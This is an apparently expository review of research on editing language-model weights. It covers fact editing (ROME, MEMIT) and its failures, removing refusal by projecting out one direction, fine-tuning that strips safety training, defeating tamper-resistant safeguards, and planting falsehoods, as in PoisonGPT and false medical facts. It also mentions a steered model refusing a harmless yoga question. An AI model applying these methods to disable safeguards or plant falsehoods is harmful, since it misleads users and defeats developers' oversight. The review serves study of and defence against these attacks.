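Other facts should stay the same. Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling, and his mother is still the same person.

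Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Even so, MEND, ROME and MEMIT averaged between 38 and 66 per cent accuracy across the models tested. Accuracy was higher when questions used another name for the same subject, at 86.8 per cent or more in every setting. The table gives GPT-2 XL's accuracy on four harder kinds of question.

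| Kind of question | MEND (%) | ROME (%) | MEMIT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences, such as the reverse relation | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Facts about the new object, such as Carminowe's profession | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Questions that reach the subject indirectly, such as through the record label | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Other facts about the subject that should not change | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

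The last row is the strongest evidence against the idea that an edit changes only its target fact. ROME's neighbourhood score measures the model's answers about other subjects, so it can stay high even when an edit to Prince's siblings disrupts the model's answers about his mother.

Larger models handled ripple effects better, but edits to facts about popular subjects led to more errors. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8 per cent for randomly chosen facts and 5.5 per cent for facts about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because popular subjects have more related facts to update. The failures were often new errors. In a sample of 200 failures from a LLaMA model edited with ROME, the model repeated the old answer in 20.5 per cent of cases, avoided answering in 45 per cent, and produced a wrong object or unrelated text in the rest.

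Stating the new fact in the prompt, with the words "Imagine that", worked much better than editing the weights. On LLaMA it beat ROME by 29 points on average. The model could evidently work out many of the consequences when the new fact was in the prompt, but changing the weights did not have the same effect.

### Letting the model finish its own answer

Many editing tests give the model more help than a user would. Suppose an edit should make the model answer "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". Under a procedure called teacher forcing, the tester supplies "Wilhelm", checks whether the model predicts "Conrad", then supplies "Conrad" even if the model predicted something else, so one mistake cannot lead to another. The tester also stops at the length of the right answer, so anything the model might have added doesn't affect its score.

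Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed this help in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. They built a set of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering tests and used six editing methods to correct answers that models had got wrong. The edited models then wrote their answers freely, and another language model judged them. On Llama 2 7B, the average success rate was 38.5 per cent, compared with about 96 per cent in earlier studies. Two of the six methods, GRACE and WISE, add new parts to the model instead of rewriting its weights, and they lowered the average with scores of 1.2 and 21.6 per cent. ROME scored 58.5 per cent and MEMIT 55.2.

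In further tests on Llama 3 8B, the ROME-edited model's score on bare questions fell only from 98.5 to 96.7 per cent when it had to build on its own words but still stopped at the right length. Leaving the answer's length to the model did far more harm. The score from the language model judge fell from 95.4 to 47.8 per cent, or from 78.3 to 55.6 when the prompt also contained instructions. Edited models often gave the new answer and then kept going. One repeated Röntgen's name over and over, and another wrote that "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". These are bad answers, but they still contain the inserted fact.

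Changing the form of the prompt can also make an edit fail. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, researchers used questions to edit facts, then prompted the model for the same facts with unfinished sentences. About 70 per cent of the successful edits failed this test. After one edit, GPT-2 XL gave 1904 as Martha Neumark's date of birth when asked directly, but completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869.

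### How many edits a model can take

With some methods, a single edit can ruin a model's performance on unrelated tasks. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested edited models on eight such tasks, including arithmetic reasoning, summarisation and dialogue. One edit with the knowledge-neuron method reduced the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's scores to near zero on all eight. With ROME, performance fluctuated and tended to fall as edits accumulated. In GPT-2 XL, one ROME edit changed about 20 per cent of the weights in the edited matrix by more than 7.7 per cent of their original value. After 15 edits, that share was 73 per cent.

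*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* describes two stages of decline as a model is repeatedly edited. At first, each ROME edit succeeds, but the model slowly forgets earlier edits and gets worse at ordinary language tasks. Somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, depending on the sample of facts, it suddenly loses nearly all the earlier edits, fails the other tasks and can no longer be edited reliably. When MEMIT was used to edit GPT-J one fact at a time, the sudden loss of earlier edits began after about 1,400 edits.

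The ROME collapses often came from a single edit, which disabled the model even when the researchers made it first. Such edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reproduces a case in which the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. The denominator in ROME's update formula was then about a thousand times outside its usual range, and so was the size of the update. Yang and colleagues note that ROME's code used keys inconsistently, so some of these collapses may come from a programming error. But they used a corrected version, and after 1,000 edits made one at a time, the edited model still answered only 0.1 per cent of the edited questions correctly. MEMIT reached at most 0.2 per cent in the same test. It did best when it inserted all 1,000 facts in a single batch, although no batch size they tried on Llama 3 brought any method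 above 30 per cent.

A model can collapse even when its scores on standard editing tests remain high. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits with five combinations of model and editor. In three of these, the model did no better than guessing on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while the edits still scored 100 per cent. One of the three was AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5 7B, though Anand estimated the second-moment matrix from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, which may have made the result worse.

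By comparison, MEMIT seemed almost harmless on the same Qwen model, lowering its exam score from 62.8 to 60.5 per cent. Anand then asked the model about facts that none of the edits had touched, giving it a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one for each question. The unedited model answered 59 per cent correctly and the edited model 45 per cent. Fine-tuning with cautious settings left the exam score unchanged, but accuracy with the documents still fell to 47 per cent. Random weight changes of the same size had almost no effect on a related measure of how well the model weighs conflicting evidence. The main results rest on only 174 facts, and real searches would rarely return such evenly matched contradictions, but ordinary editing tests would not have revealed this damage.

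To preserve a model's other abilities, Gu and colleagues proposed RECT, which keeps the 40 per cent of an update's entries that are largest relative to the original weights and sets the rest to zero. It kept over 94 per cent of the editing performance and protected most of the other abilities, but they did not establish whether it works for larger numbers of edits. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, link the collapse to damage in a weight matrix's dominant singular directions, the ones it amplifies most. Their method, REVIVE, protects these directions, and they report that it substantially preserved general abilities in tests of up to 20,000 edits.

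Other work is less encouraging. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every method it tested on Llama 3.1 8B eventually declined as edits accumulated, some sooner than others. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) still shows a gap on Llama 3 8B between adding facts in sequence and adding them all at once.

### One edit or thousands

These faults matter more to a maintainer than to an attacker. A maintainer has to change many facts, preserve earlier edits while making new ones, and keep the facts that follow from each edit consistent with it. An attacker may need only one false answer. They can choose the subject and the layer, test the result, and start again from a clean copy if the edit breaks the model.

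The methods also work best when making single edits. Yang and colleagues found that single edits had only minor side effects on unrelated questions. When models answered freely, ROME's success rate on CounterFact's false statements was between 84 and 88 per cent on the three models they tested. However, an attacker could not count on side effects being minor. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, single ROME edits to Llama 3.1 8B cut the score for preserving unrelated knowledge from 56.7 to 23.4.

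Inconsistent answers could also expose the edit. A user who asked about Nicholas Carminowe's siblings might get an answer that leaves out Prince, and an edited model might contradict the planted answer as it generates more text. This may be more likely with models that write out their reasoning. *CRANE* (2026), which studied such models that handle both images and text, found that they reason about contradictions instead of passively accepting them. It also found that some edits destroy the format of the written reasoning, which a user could notice without knowing anything about the fact.

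A contradiction between an edited fact and related facts shows up only if someone asks a question that exposes it, and a wrong answer does not prove tampering. Before any edit, LLaMA could correctly answer about 49 per cent of Cohen and colleagues' follow-up questions for randomly chosen facts and 87 per cent for popular subjects. Errors about an obscure person or company would therefore look less suspicious, and fewer related facts would contradict the false one. A falsehood about a famous subject could mislead more people, but it would be harder to make consistent, and more users would know enough to notice it.

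## Can a general behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, be edited too?

Researchers have found ways to edit general behaviours such as flattery, rudeness and refusal. ROME and the methods that followed it change a model's answers about one subject, but these behaviours can turn up in a conversation about anything, so an editor has no single subject to look up. Some researchers instead add and subtract whole sets of weights, and others remove one direction from the residual stream. Refusal has received the most attention because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone who downloads the weights can try to undo that training on their own copy.

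### Arithmetic on whole models

Fine-tuning moves a model's weights from one set of values to another. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, showed that an editor can store this movement and reuse it. They subtracted the original weights, θ, from the fine-tuned weights, θ′, and called the result a task vector:

τ = θ′ − θ

The editor can then add any multiple of τ to the original model, or to another model with the same architecture:

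new weights = θ + λτ

With λ = 1, this gives back the fine-tuned model. A negative λ moves the weights the opposite way. Suppose a model has only two weights, (2, 5), and fine-tuning on rude text moves them to (3, 4). The task vector is (1, −1), and subtracting it from the original weights gives (1, 6).

Ilharco and colleagues made GPT-2 Large less toxic. They fine-tuned it on online comments with high toxicity scores, which made it more toxic, and then subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The table compares this with other changes, using a thousand texts generated by each version. Lower perplexity is better.

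| Change to GPT-2 Large | Toxic texts (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuning on toxic comments | 57 | 16.6 |
| Subtracting the toxic task vector | 0.8 | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments | 1.8 | 17.2 |
| Training to predict toxic comments worse | 0.0 | over 10 billion |
| Adding a random vector of the same size | 4.8 | 16.4 |

Subtraction removed more toxicity than fine-tuning on polite comments did, and did slightly less damage to the model's other predictions. Training the model to do worse on toxic comments eliminated its toxic output but left it unable to predict ordinary text. The random vector changed nothing, so an edit's direction matters as well as its size.

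Task vectors can also combine skills. A single model with the vectors for two image-classification tasks added kept, on average, 98.9 per cent of the accuracy of two specialised models. With the vectors for all eight tasks added, the best model kept 91.2 per cent. Ilharco and colleagues observed that vectors for different tasks are usually almost at right angles to one another, which may be why they interfere so little. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a critical assumption of the method and warns that combined vectors can produce behaviour that simple addition would not predict.

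Adding and subtracting task vectors may work because fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the model responds almost linearly, so that twice the change has twice the effect. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) tested this by replacing image models with linear approximations of themselves. Adding task vectors then worked noticeably less well, so the non-linear part of the model must contribute. But subtracting them worked better than in the original models, and researchers still can't fully explain why the arithmetic works.

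Other groups have since subtracted vectors to make models safer. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) lists uses of this method to reduce untruthful answers, social biases and hallucinations, which are fluent statements with no basis in fact. Someone who wanted a biased or untruthful model could add the same vectors.

### Subtracting one behaviour from its opposite

A task vector contains everything that fine-tuning changed. A model trained on flattering answers to short questions learns to flatter, but may also pick up the topics, length and tone of the examples. Fierro and Roger (2026), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, try to isolate the behaviour with a method called contrastive weight steering. They fine-tune two copies of a model, one on examples of the behaviour and one on examples of its opposite, and subtract one set of weights from the other:

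w = θ₊ − θ₋

They then add a multiple of w to the model to strengthen the behaviour, or subtract it to weaken it. Whatever both copies learned should cancel out in w. Suppose flattering examples move the two-weight model from (2, 5) to (4, 6), and frank ones move it to (2, 6). Both sets raised the second weight by 1, perhaps because they used the same question format. The difference between the copies is (2, 0), so adding or subtracting it doesn't change the second weight.

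Fierro and Roger generated the training examples by instructing the model to show a trait, or the opposite trait, while it answered simple questions. They then trained the copies on these answers without the instruction. They deliberately kept the training set narrow because developers may be able to judge a model's behaviour only in situations much simpler than those it will meet in use, and so need a method that carries over from simple cases to harder ones.

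Fierro and Roger compared their method, weight steering, with activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. They tested both methods for sycophancy on questions unlike the training examples. Weight steering could often change the model's behaviour more before it began to damage general abilities. It was better particularly at changing the content of answers, while activation steering was weak on these tests.

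They also used both methods to make a model misaligned, by steering it towards an "evil" character and giving it multiple-choice questions with ethical and unethical options. The effect of activation steering carried over less well when the model had to answer directly. When the model first reasoned in writing, activation steering more often made its final answer contradict that reasoning, although the results depended surprisingly heavily on the exact question format.

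Weight steering can also repair some of the damage that ordinary fine-tuning does. Fierro and Roger trained a model never to refuse school mathematics questions, then asked it harmful questions phrased as mathematics problems. Adding a weight vector for refusal restored some refusals and kept the mathematics gain. Activation steering with the same refusal examples did not work in this test. Mixing refusal examples into the mathematics training was another remedy, and it generalised surprisingly well.

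Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples sometimes makes it behave badly in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. A weight vector may help developers notice this during training. With a few exceptions, the weight changes from such training pointed more towards the "evil" vector than those from harmless training. A developer could measure this without finding a prompt that brings out the bad behaviour, but Fierro and Roger call the evidence preliminary. They measured side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests, and compared their method with just one kind of activation steering.

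### One direction for refusal

Task arithmetic and weight steering both begin with fine-tuning. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a way to remove refusal without it. They studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the residual stream over a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, then took the difference between the averages. Doing this at different layers and tokens gave several candidate directions, and they kept the one that controlled refusal best with the least effect on other behaviour.

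Adding this refusal direction to the stream made the models refuse harmless requests. One of Google's Gemma models declined to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction made the models answer harmful requests that they normally refused.

Removing a direction is a projection. Let r be a vector of length 1 that points along the direction. The product r · x measures how far the stream x extends along r, and subtracting that part leaves

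x′ = x − (r · x)r

In two dimensions, if r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 5), then r · x = 7 and the part of x along r is 7r = (4.2, 5.6). Subtracting that part from x leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to r and so has no component along it.

An editor can build the same operation into the weights. If a matrix W writes its output to the stream, the altered matrix

W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

gives the old output with the part along r already taken out. When W is the identity matrix, this comes to

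W′ = [[0.64, −0.48], [−0.48, 0.36]]

which turns (5, 5) into (0.8, −0.6), as before. Every other input also comes out at right angles to r.

The change to W is a rank-one update, like ROME's, but it removes the component along r from the matrix's output for every input, whereas ROME's sets the output for one key. If nothing that writes to the stream can add r, the stream never contains r. Arditi and colleagues showed that editing the weights in this way is mathematically equivalent to removing the direction while the model runs. Removing one direction from a stream of 4,096 dimensions leaves 4,095, which helps to explain why the model can still work.

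Arditi and colleagues tested some of the edited models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test, and used a classifier to decide whether each model had complied. They ran the test with and without the developer's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message.

| Model | Complied before the edit, with system prompt (%) | After, with system prompt (%) | After, without it (%) |
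|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |

After the edit, Llama 2 still refused most harmful requests when it was given its system prompt. This offers little protection, because someone who runs the model privately can leave the prompt out.

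The edit did little harm to the models' other abilities. Llama 3 70B scored 79.9 per cent on the MMLU exam before the edit and 79.8 after, and its score on school mathematics problems went from 91.2 to 90.8 per cent. But scores consistently fell on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. The largest model in each family lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that many of the test's questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

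The direction also helps explain how some prompt attacks work. Arditi and colleagues took a gibberish phrase that made Qwen 1.8B comply with harmful requests and found that adding it to a request strongly suppressed the refusal direction. Attention heads that normally add to this direction had shifted their attention from the request to the gibberish. The study examined only one phrase and one model, so other attacks may work differently.

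They named the direction for what it does, and cautioned that it might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety in several languages, Zhao and others later found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. The signal that a request is harmful can therefore remain in a model's activations after an attack has suppressed the refusal.

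### Whether there is only one

One direction is enough to control refusal, but other directions can control it too. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions with gradients instead of taking the difference between two averages. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of directions that control refusal. A cone here is the set of all combinations of a few basic directions with no negative weights, so it contains infinitely many directions.

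Two directions at right angles can still affect each other, because removing one in an early layer can change how strongly the other appears in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that stay unaffected when one of the others is removed, and again found several. They concluded that more than one mechanism drives refusal. Their gradient search also found directions that did less damage when removed, with a drop in TruthfulQA score about 40 per cent smaller.

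Models also refuse for different reasons, for example because a request is dangerous, incomplete or beyond their abilities. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal and found that many of them differed substantially. Yet adding any of the 11 had much the same effect on how often the model refused, and raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing information.

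The directions' effects differed more when Joad and colleagues removed them. Removing the direction for safety refusals sharply reduced those refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Removing a single direction computed from all 11 categories suppressed refusals much more widely.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, measured how many directions an editor needs to control refusal. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction was enough in both models they tested, and adding more brought little improvement. Different ways of computing that direction gave different directions that worked about equally well. But when an instruction told the models to refuse every request, even five directions did not control refusal reliably. *Over-Refusal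 and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that mistaken refusals of harmless requests also involve more dimensions than refusals of harmful ones, so removing one or two directions may not remove them.

The later results therefore correct the explanation in Arditi and colleagues' paper more than its practical conclusion. Refusal has a complicated structure that a single direction cannot fully explain, but any one of several directions is still enough to disable safety refusals.

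### Fine-tuning as the older route

People could remove safeguards by fine-tuning before anyone had identified a refusal direction. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested how much training this takes. They used Llama 2 7B, whose weights are open, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune only through OpenAI's servers. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests, in 11 categories taken from the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate the replies.

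Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, and it then responded to nearly any harmful instruction, including kinds of request that the examples did not cover. Developers use thousands or millions of examples for safety training. The researchers then wrote ten examples that contained nothing explicitly toxic but trained the model to put obedience first. Fine-tuning on these also removed most of the safeguards from both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, so a provider that screens customers' training data for harmful text could miss such an attack.

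Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on popular sets of ordinary instructions, such as Alpaca and Dolly, and found that the models became more willing to answer harmful requests, though the deliberate attacks had a larger effect. A company that adapts a model for schoolchildren might therefore weaken its safeguards without knowing it.

Projecting out a direction requires only requests and no gradient training, whereas fine-tuning for this purpose generally requires examples of the answers the attacker wants. Arditi and colleagues estimated that the projection would cost less than $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning can be applied to more models, however, because some providers sell it for closed models, whose matrices customers cannot edit.

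Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, investigated why so little is enough. They scored each weight in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 by how much the model's refusals depended on it, and separately by how much the model's ordinary answers did. They then compared the two sets of scores to find weights that mattered for refusing but not for much else.

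These made up about 3 per cent of the weights. Removing them raised the share of harmful requests that the models answered from zero to more than 90 per cent, while average accuracy on six ordinary tasks changed little. Wei and colleagues also divided each weight matrix into rank-one components and found that about 2.5 per cent of these were critical to safety. Three per cent of a 7-billion-parameter model is still around 200 million numbers, but the safeguards can be removed while most of the model stays unchanged.

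This suggested an obvious defence, freezing the critical weights during fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues found that it resisted only minor changes to the model. They suspect that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. As with the facts that Hase and colleagues edited, knowing which weights currently produce a behaviour does not reveal every way to override it.

A provider of a closed model could enforce such a restriction on its own servers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change whichever weights they choose, so any protection has to be built into the weights themselves.

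### Safeguards that are meant to last

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tried to build in such protection with a training method called TAR, described in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack fails. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that their safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one update of the weights. That would be a large improvement, since *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More* (2025) found that fine-tuning could undo leading methods of unlearning, which try to delete dangerous knowledge from a finished model, within 16 steps.

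Outside testers were more sceptical about how long such protection lasts. Casper and colleagues' 2026 review of safeguards for open-weight models draws on a 2024 critique of defences of this kind by Qi and others. Test results can depend heavily on the settings the attacker chooses, and a model that resists one kind of tampering may fail against another. A developer who tries only a few attacks can therefore become overconfident in a safeguard. Models with defences that survive repeated fine-tuning also tend to lose some general knowledge and fluency.

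Casper and colleagues conclude that the best defences withstand several hundred steps of fine-tuning in independent tests. The defences' inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but one step can use several examples, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Casper and colleagues suggest that one weakness is that each method trains the model against only a narrow class of attacks.

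Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien and others (2025) removed material about biological threats from the data for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. According to Casper and colleagues, models trained on filtered data have resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning, and O'Brien's filter used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model. The filter also removed many harmless documents. Removing refusals from a filtered model is less useful to an attacker, because it does not restore the missing knowledge.

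Filtering has failed in other circumstances. When O'Brien and others put a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats. An attacker with the right documents, or a model that can search the web, might get around filtering this way. OpenAI researchers found that a version of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, which suggests that the details matter. Casper and colleagues also report that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science or engineering but not for simpler tendencies such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests, so it can limit what a model knows without making its refusals harder to remove.

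Most of these tests assume that the attacker will fine-tune the model. Two papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning cover attacks that involve no training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tests three models: Qwen3.5-9B, a small model called SafeLM that was pretrained with safety measures, and a version of Llama 3.2 with a "self-destructive" safeguard, which should ruin the model if someone fine-tunes it for harm. The researchers either manipulated the prompt and the opening of the model's reply, or removed refusal from the activations while the model ran. Both methods substantially increased harmful replies, even from models with safeguards meant to make them more robust to fine-tuning.

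*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports on a similar pair of attacks on defended models, including some with TAR. Across three sets of harmful requests, the success rate rose from under 10 per cent to between 16 and 97 per cent. Neither attack computed gradients, and both needed very little computing power. TAR is designed to resist retraining, which may explain why it does not necessarily protect against someone who finds and removes the refusal direction.

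Even a safeguard that withstands thousands of steps of fine-tuning may not delay an attacker for long. Casper and colleagues estimate that this many steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable training data could be a greater obstacle, but nobody has established how much it would slow an attacker.

Better testing would at least give developers a more accurate picture of a model before they release it. *TamperBench* (2026) combines attacks on weights and on activations in one set of tests, and tries many settings for each. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* recommends that developers also test attacks through the prompt. Few developers seem to do any of this. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, with published results from adversarial fine-tuning done before release.

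## Can planted falsehoods pass unnoticed in a model that otherwise works?

An altered model can mislead other people only if it seems sound. Several groups have used the fact-editing methods described earlier to test whether a model with a planted falsehood can still seem sound.

### PoisonGPT

In the best-known attempt, *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin planted a false fact in GPT-J and put the altered model online. They worked for Mithril Security, which was developing software to trace where models come from. They used ROME, the rank-one method, to make the model answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first person to set foot on the moon. When they asked it about something else, the answer looked correct.

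The researchers uploaded the model to Hugging Face, a site where people share open-weight models, under an account name that left one letter out of EleutherAI, the group that made GPT-J. In their scenario, a school downloads the model for a history chatbot, which then repeats the falsehood to students. According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), the page had a warning that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but it did not mention the falsehood.

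Huynh and Hardouin ran both versions on ToxiGen, a toxic-language test, to see whether ordinary tests would catch the edit. Accuracy differed by only 0.1 per cent. They argued that if a site screened models this way, the altered version would pass whenever the original did. But ToxiGen has nothing to do with the moon landing, and almost any edit that left the model working would probably have passed. Huynh and Hardouin also wrote that the model stayed accurate on every prompt except the target, but they reported no test of its other facts. Later descriptions sometimes go further than this evidence. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) write in *Lazare, veni foras* that the model kept its normal performance on standard benchmarks, but Huynh and Hardouin gave a figure for only one.

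Hugging Face disabled the repository after the company revealed what it had done. By then people had downloaded the model more than 40 times. Huynh told Vice that those who downloaded it probably knew about the planted fact and wanted to study it, that use in a real product was unlikely, and that the consequences were minor. He also thought it highly unlikely that anyone had reached the model by mistyping EleutherAI's name. The demonstration therefore gives no evidence that real users were harmed or that the misspelled name would have fooled anyone. MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes PoisonGPT among its case studies from 2023 and describes it as a demonstration.

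Huynh and Hardouin were arguing for provenance, because nobody could verify which data and training code had produced a given set of weights. Publishing the data and code would not solve this, since repeating the training is often too expensive and small random differences in hardware and software would produce different weights anyway. Their company, Mithril, planned a product called AICert to provide cryptographic proof of a model's origin. Hugging Face agreed that provenance was important, but told Vice that Mithril's framing served as an advertisement for the company. That commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about the article's wider warnings, such as the claim that poisoned models could shake entire democracies. The edit itself is easier to believe, since Meng and colleagues had already rewritten facts in the same model.

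### Why an average score misses one false fact

An attacker doesn't need any special technique to keep a benchmark score steady after changing one fact. The score is an average over many questions. If an edit changes the answers to m of the N questions in a test, the score moves by at most

100 × m / N percentage points

Changing one answer from right to wrong lowers a model's accuracy by 0.01 percentage points on a test with 10,000 questions, and by 0.1 points on a test with 1,000.

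Usually m will be zero, because the edit can affect the score only if the test includes a question about the altered fact. Suppose a model can answer 10 million factual questions and a test draws 10,000 of them at random. The chance that the test includes one particular question is 1 in 1,000. The test would need 5 million questions to have an even chance of including it. If the edit disturbed 100 facts instead of one, the original test would have about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Even then, the score would probably change by only 0.01 percentage points.

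A tester who has never seen the original model also doesn't know exactly what score to expect. For a model that answers 60 per cent of questions correctly, the typical error that comes from the choice of questions is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 10,000) ≈ 0.005

or half a percentage point, about 50 times the effect of one changed answer. A tester with a trusted copy of the original can avoid this problem by giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers one by one. This would also reveal changes that cancel out in the average, as when an edit spoils thirty answers and happens to correct thirty others. But it still reveals nothing unless the edit affects one of the questions.

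Asking directly about a planted falsehood can expose it immediately, so a narrow test may catch one that a broad test misses. A hospital that relied on a model for 2,000 facts about drug doses could check each fact in three wordings with 6,000 questions, but it could not check everything a patient might ask.

### False medical facts

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, tested 1,025 false medical statements on open-weight models, including GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o generated the test items, and a doctor who reviewed 50 of them found 47 consistent with the intended falsehood.

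The researchers applied ROME's formula to one matrix and reported changing 1.1 per cent of the model's weights. In GPT-J, that is the size of the whole matrix, which holds about 67 million (4,096 × 16,384) of the model's 6 billion weights.

*Medical Foundation Models are Susceptible to Targeted Misinformation Attacks* (2023), the earlier version of the study by Han, Nebelung and colleagues, gives detailed results for GPT-J on a similar set of 1,038 statements. Before the edits, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 2.4 per cent of cases. Afterwards it did so in 99.7 per cent, and in 95.0 per cent when the wording changed. These results only compare probabilities, so they don't establish that the model would state the falsehood in an open-ended answer.

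Han and colleagues also examined the models' responses to related prompts. After an edit claiming that ramipril, a drug for high blood pressure, treats low blood pressure, they asked how the drug works and what its side effects are. They used a BERT model trained on biomedical text to measure how similar the answers were to the planted statement. For 79.8 per cent of the prompts, the answers were more similar to it than before the edit. Random changes would give about 50 per cent, so the falsehood did spread, though less widely than 79.8 per cent may suggest.

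Sample conversations show both successes and failures. One edit attributed Rocky Mountain spotted fever, which ticks transmit, to mosquito bites. When asked about treatment, GPT-J advised avoiding mosquitoes. Another edit presented insulin as a remedy for low blood sugar, which it causes. The model repeated the falsehood but then called insulin's action "hypoglycemia inducing", meaning it lowers blood sugar. A doctor would probably notice the contradiction, but a patient might not. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine*, a study of manipulated prompts and fine-tuning, found that models could produce plausible justifications for wrong conclusions, which makes errors harder for people outside the field to spot.

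Han and colleagues say the edited models kept their performance on other biomedical tasks. Their evidence is mainly perplexity, which for GPT-J was 7.82 both before and after the edits. Perplexity is an average over every token in a body of text, so, like a benchmark score, it barely changes when one fact is altered. Han and colleagues also wrote a false statement related to each of 1,048 questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, and the altered Llama 3 8B answered 36.0 per cent of the questions differently from the original. A different answer is not always wrong, and the test covered only questions they had deliberately targeted, so the effect on general medical scores remains unclear.

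Researchers have suggested checking a model's answers against a medical database such as PubMed. This could catch a falsehood even if no one knew which fact the attacker had chosen. However, they warn that search results can vary with the wording of the query, and that the retrieved documents may be outdated or biased.

### Common myths, specialised claims and prejudice

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, compared two kinds of misinformation on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One kind contradicts common knowledge, such as "Vaccines contain microchips". The other uses specialised terms, such as "Osteoblasts impede myelination", a false claim about bone cells and the coating of nerves. They tested ROME, single-layer fine-tuning and in-context editing, which puts the false claim in the prompt and changes no weights. The table gives the average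 success rate across the five models.

| Editor | Kind of claim | Direct question (%) | Reworded question (%) | Related question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Common knowledge | 74 | 49 | 50 |
| ROME | Specialised | 65 | 48 | 16 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | Common knowledge | 60 | 45 | 49 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | Specialised | 51 | 37 | 32 |
| In-context editing | Common knowledge | 92 | 77 | 85 |
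| In-context editing | Specialised | 89 | 83 | 53 |

A related question might use another name for the subject, such as "immunizations" for vaccines. The unedited models already gave the false answer to some questions, but rarely to more than about 10 per cent. In-context editing did best, as in Cohen and colleagues' tests, but it requires control of the prompt, so it would not help someone who only supplies the weights.

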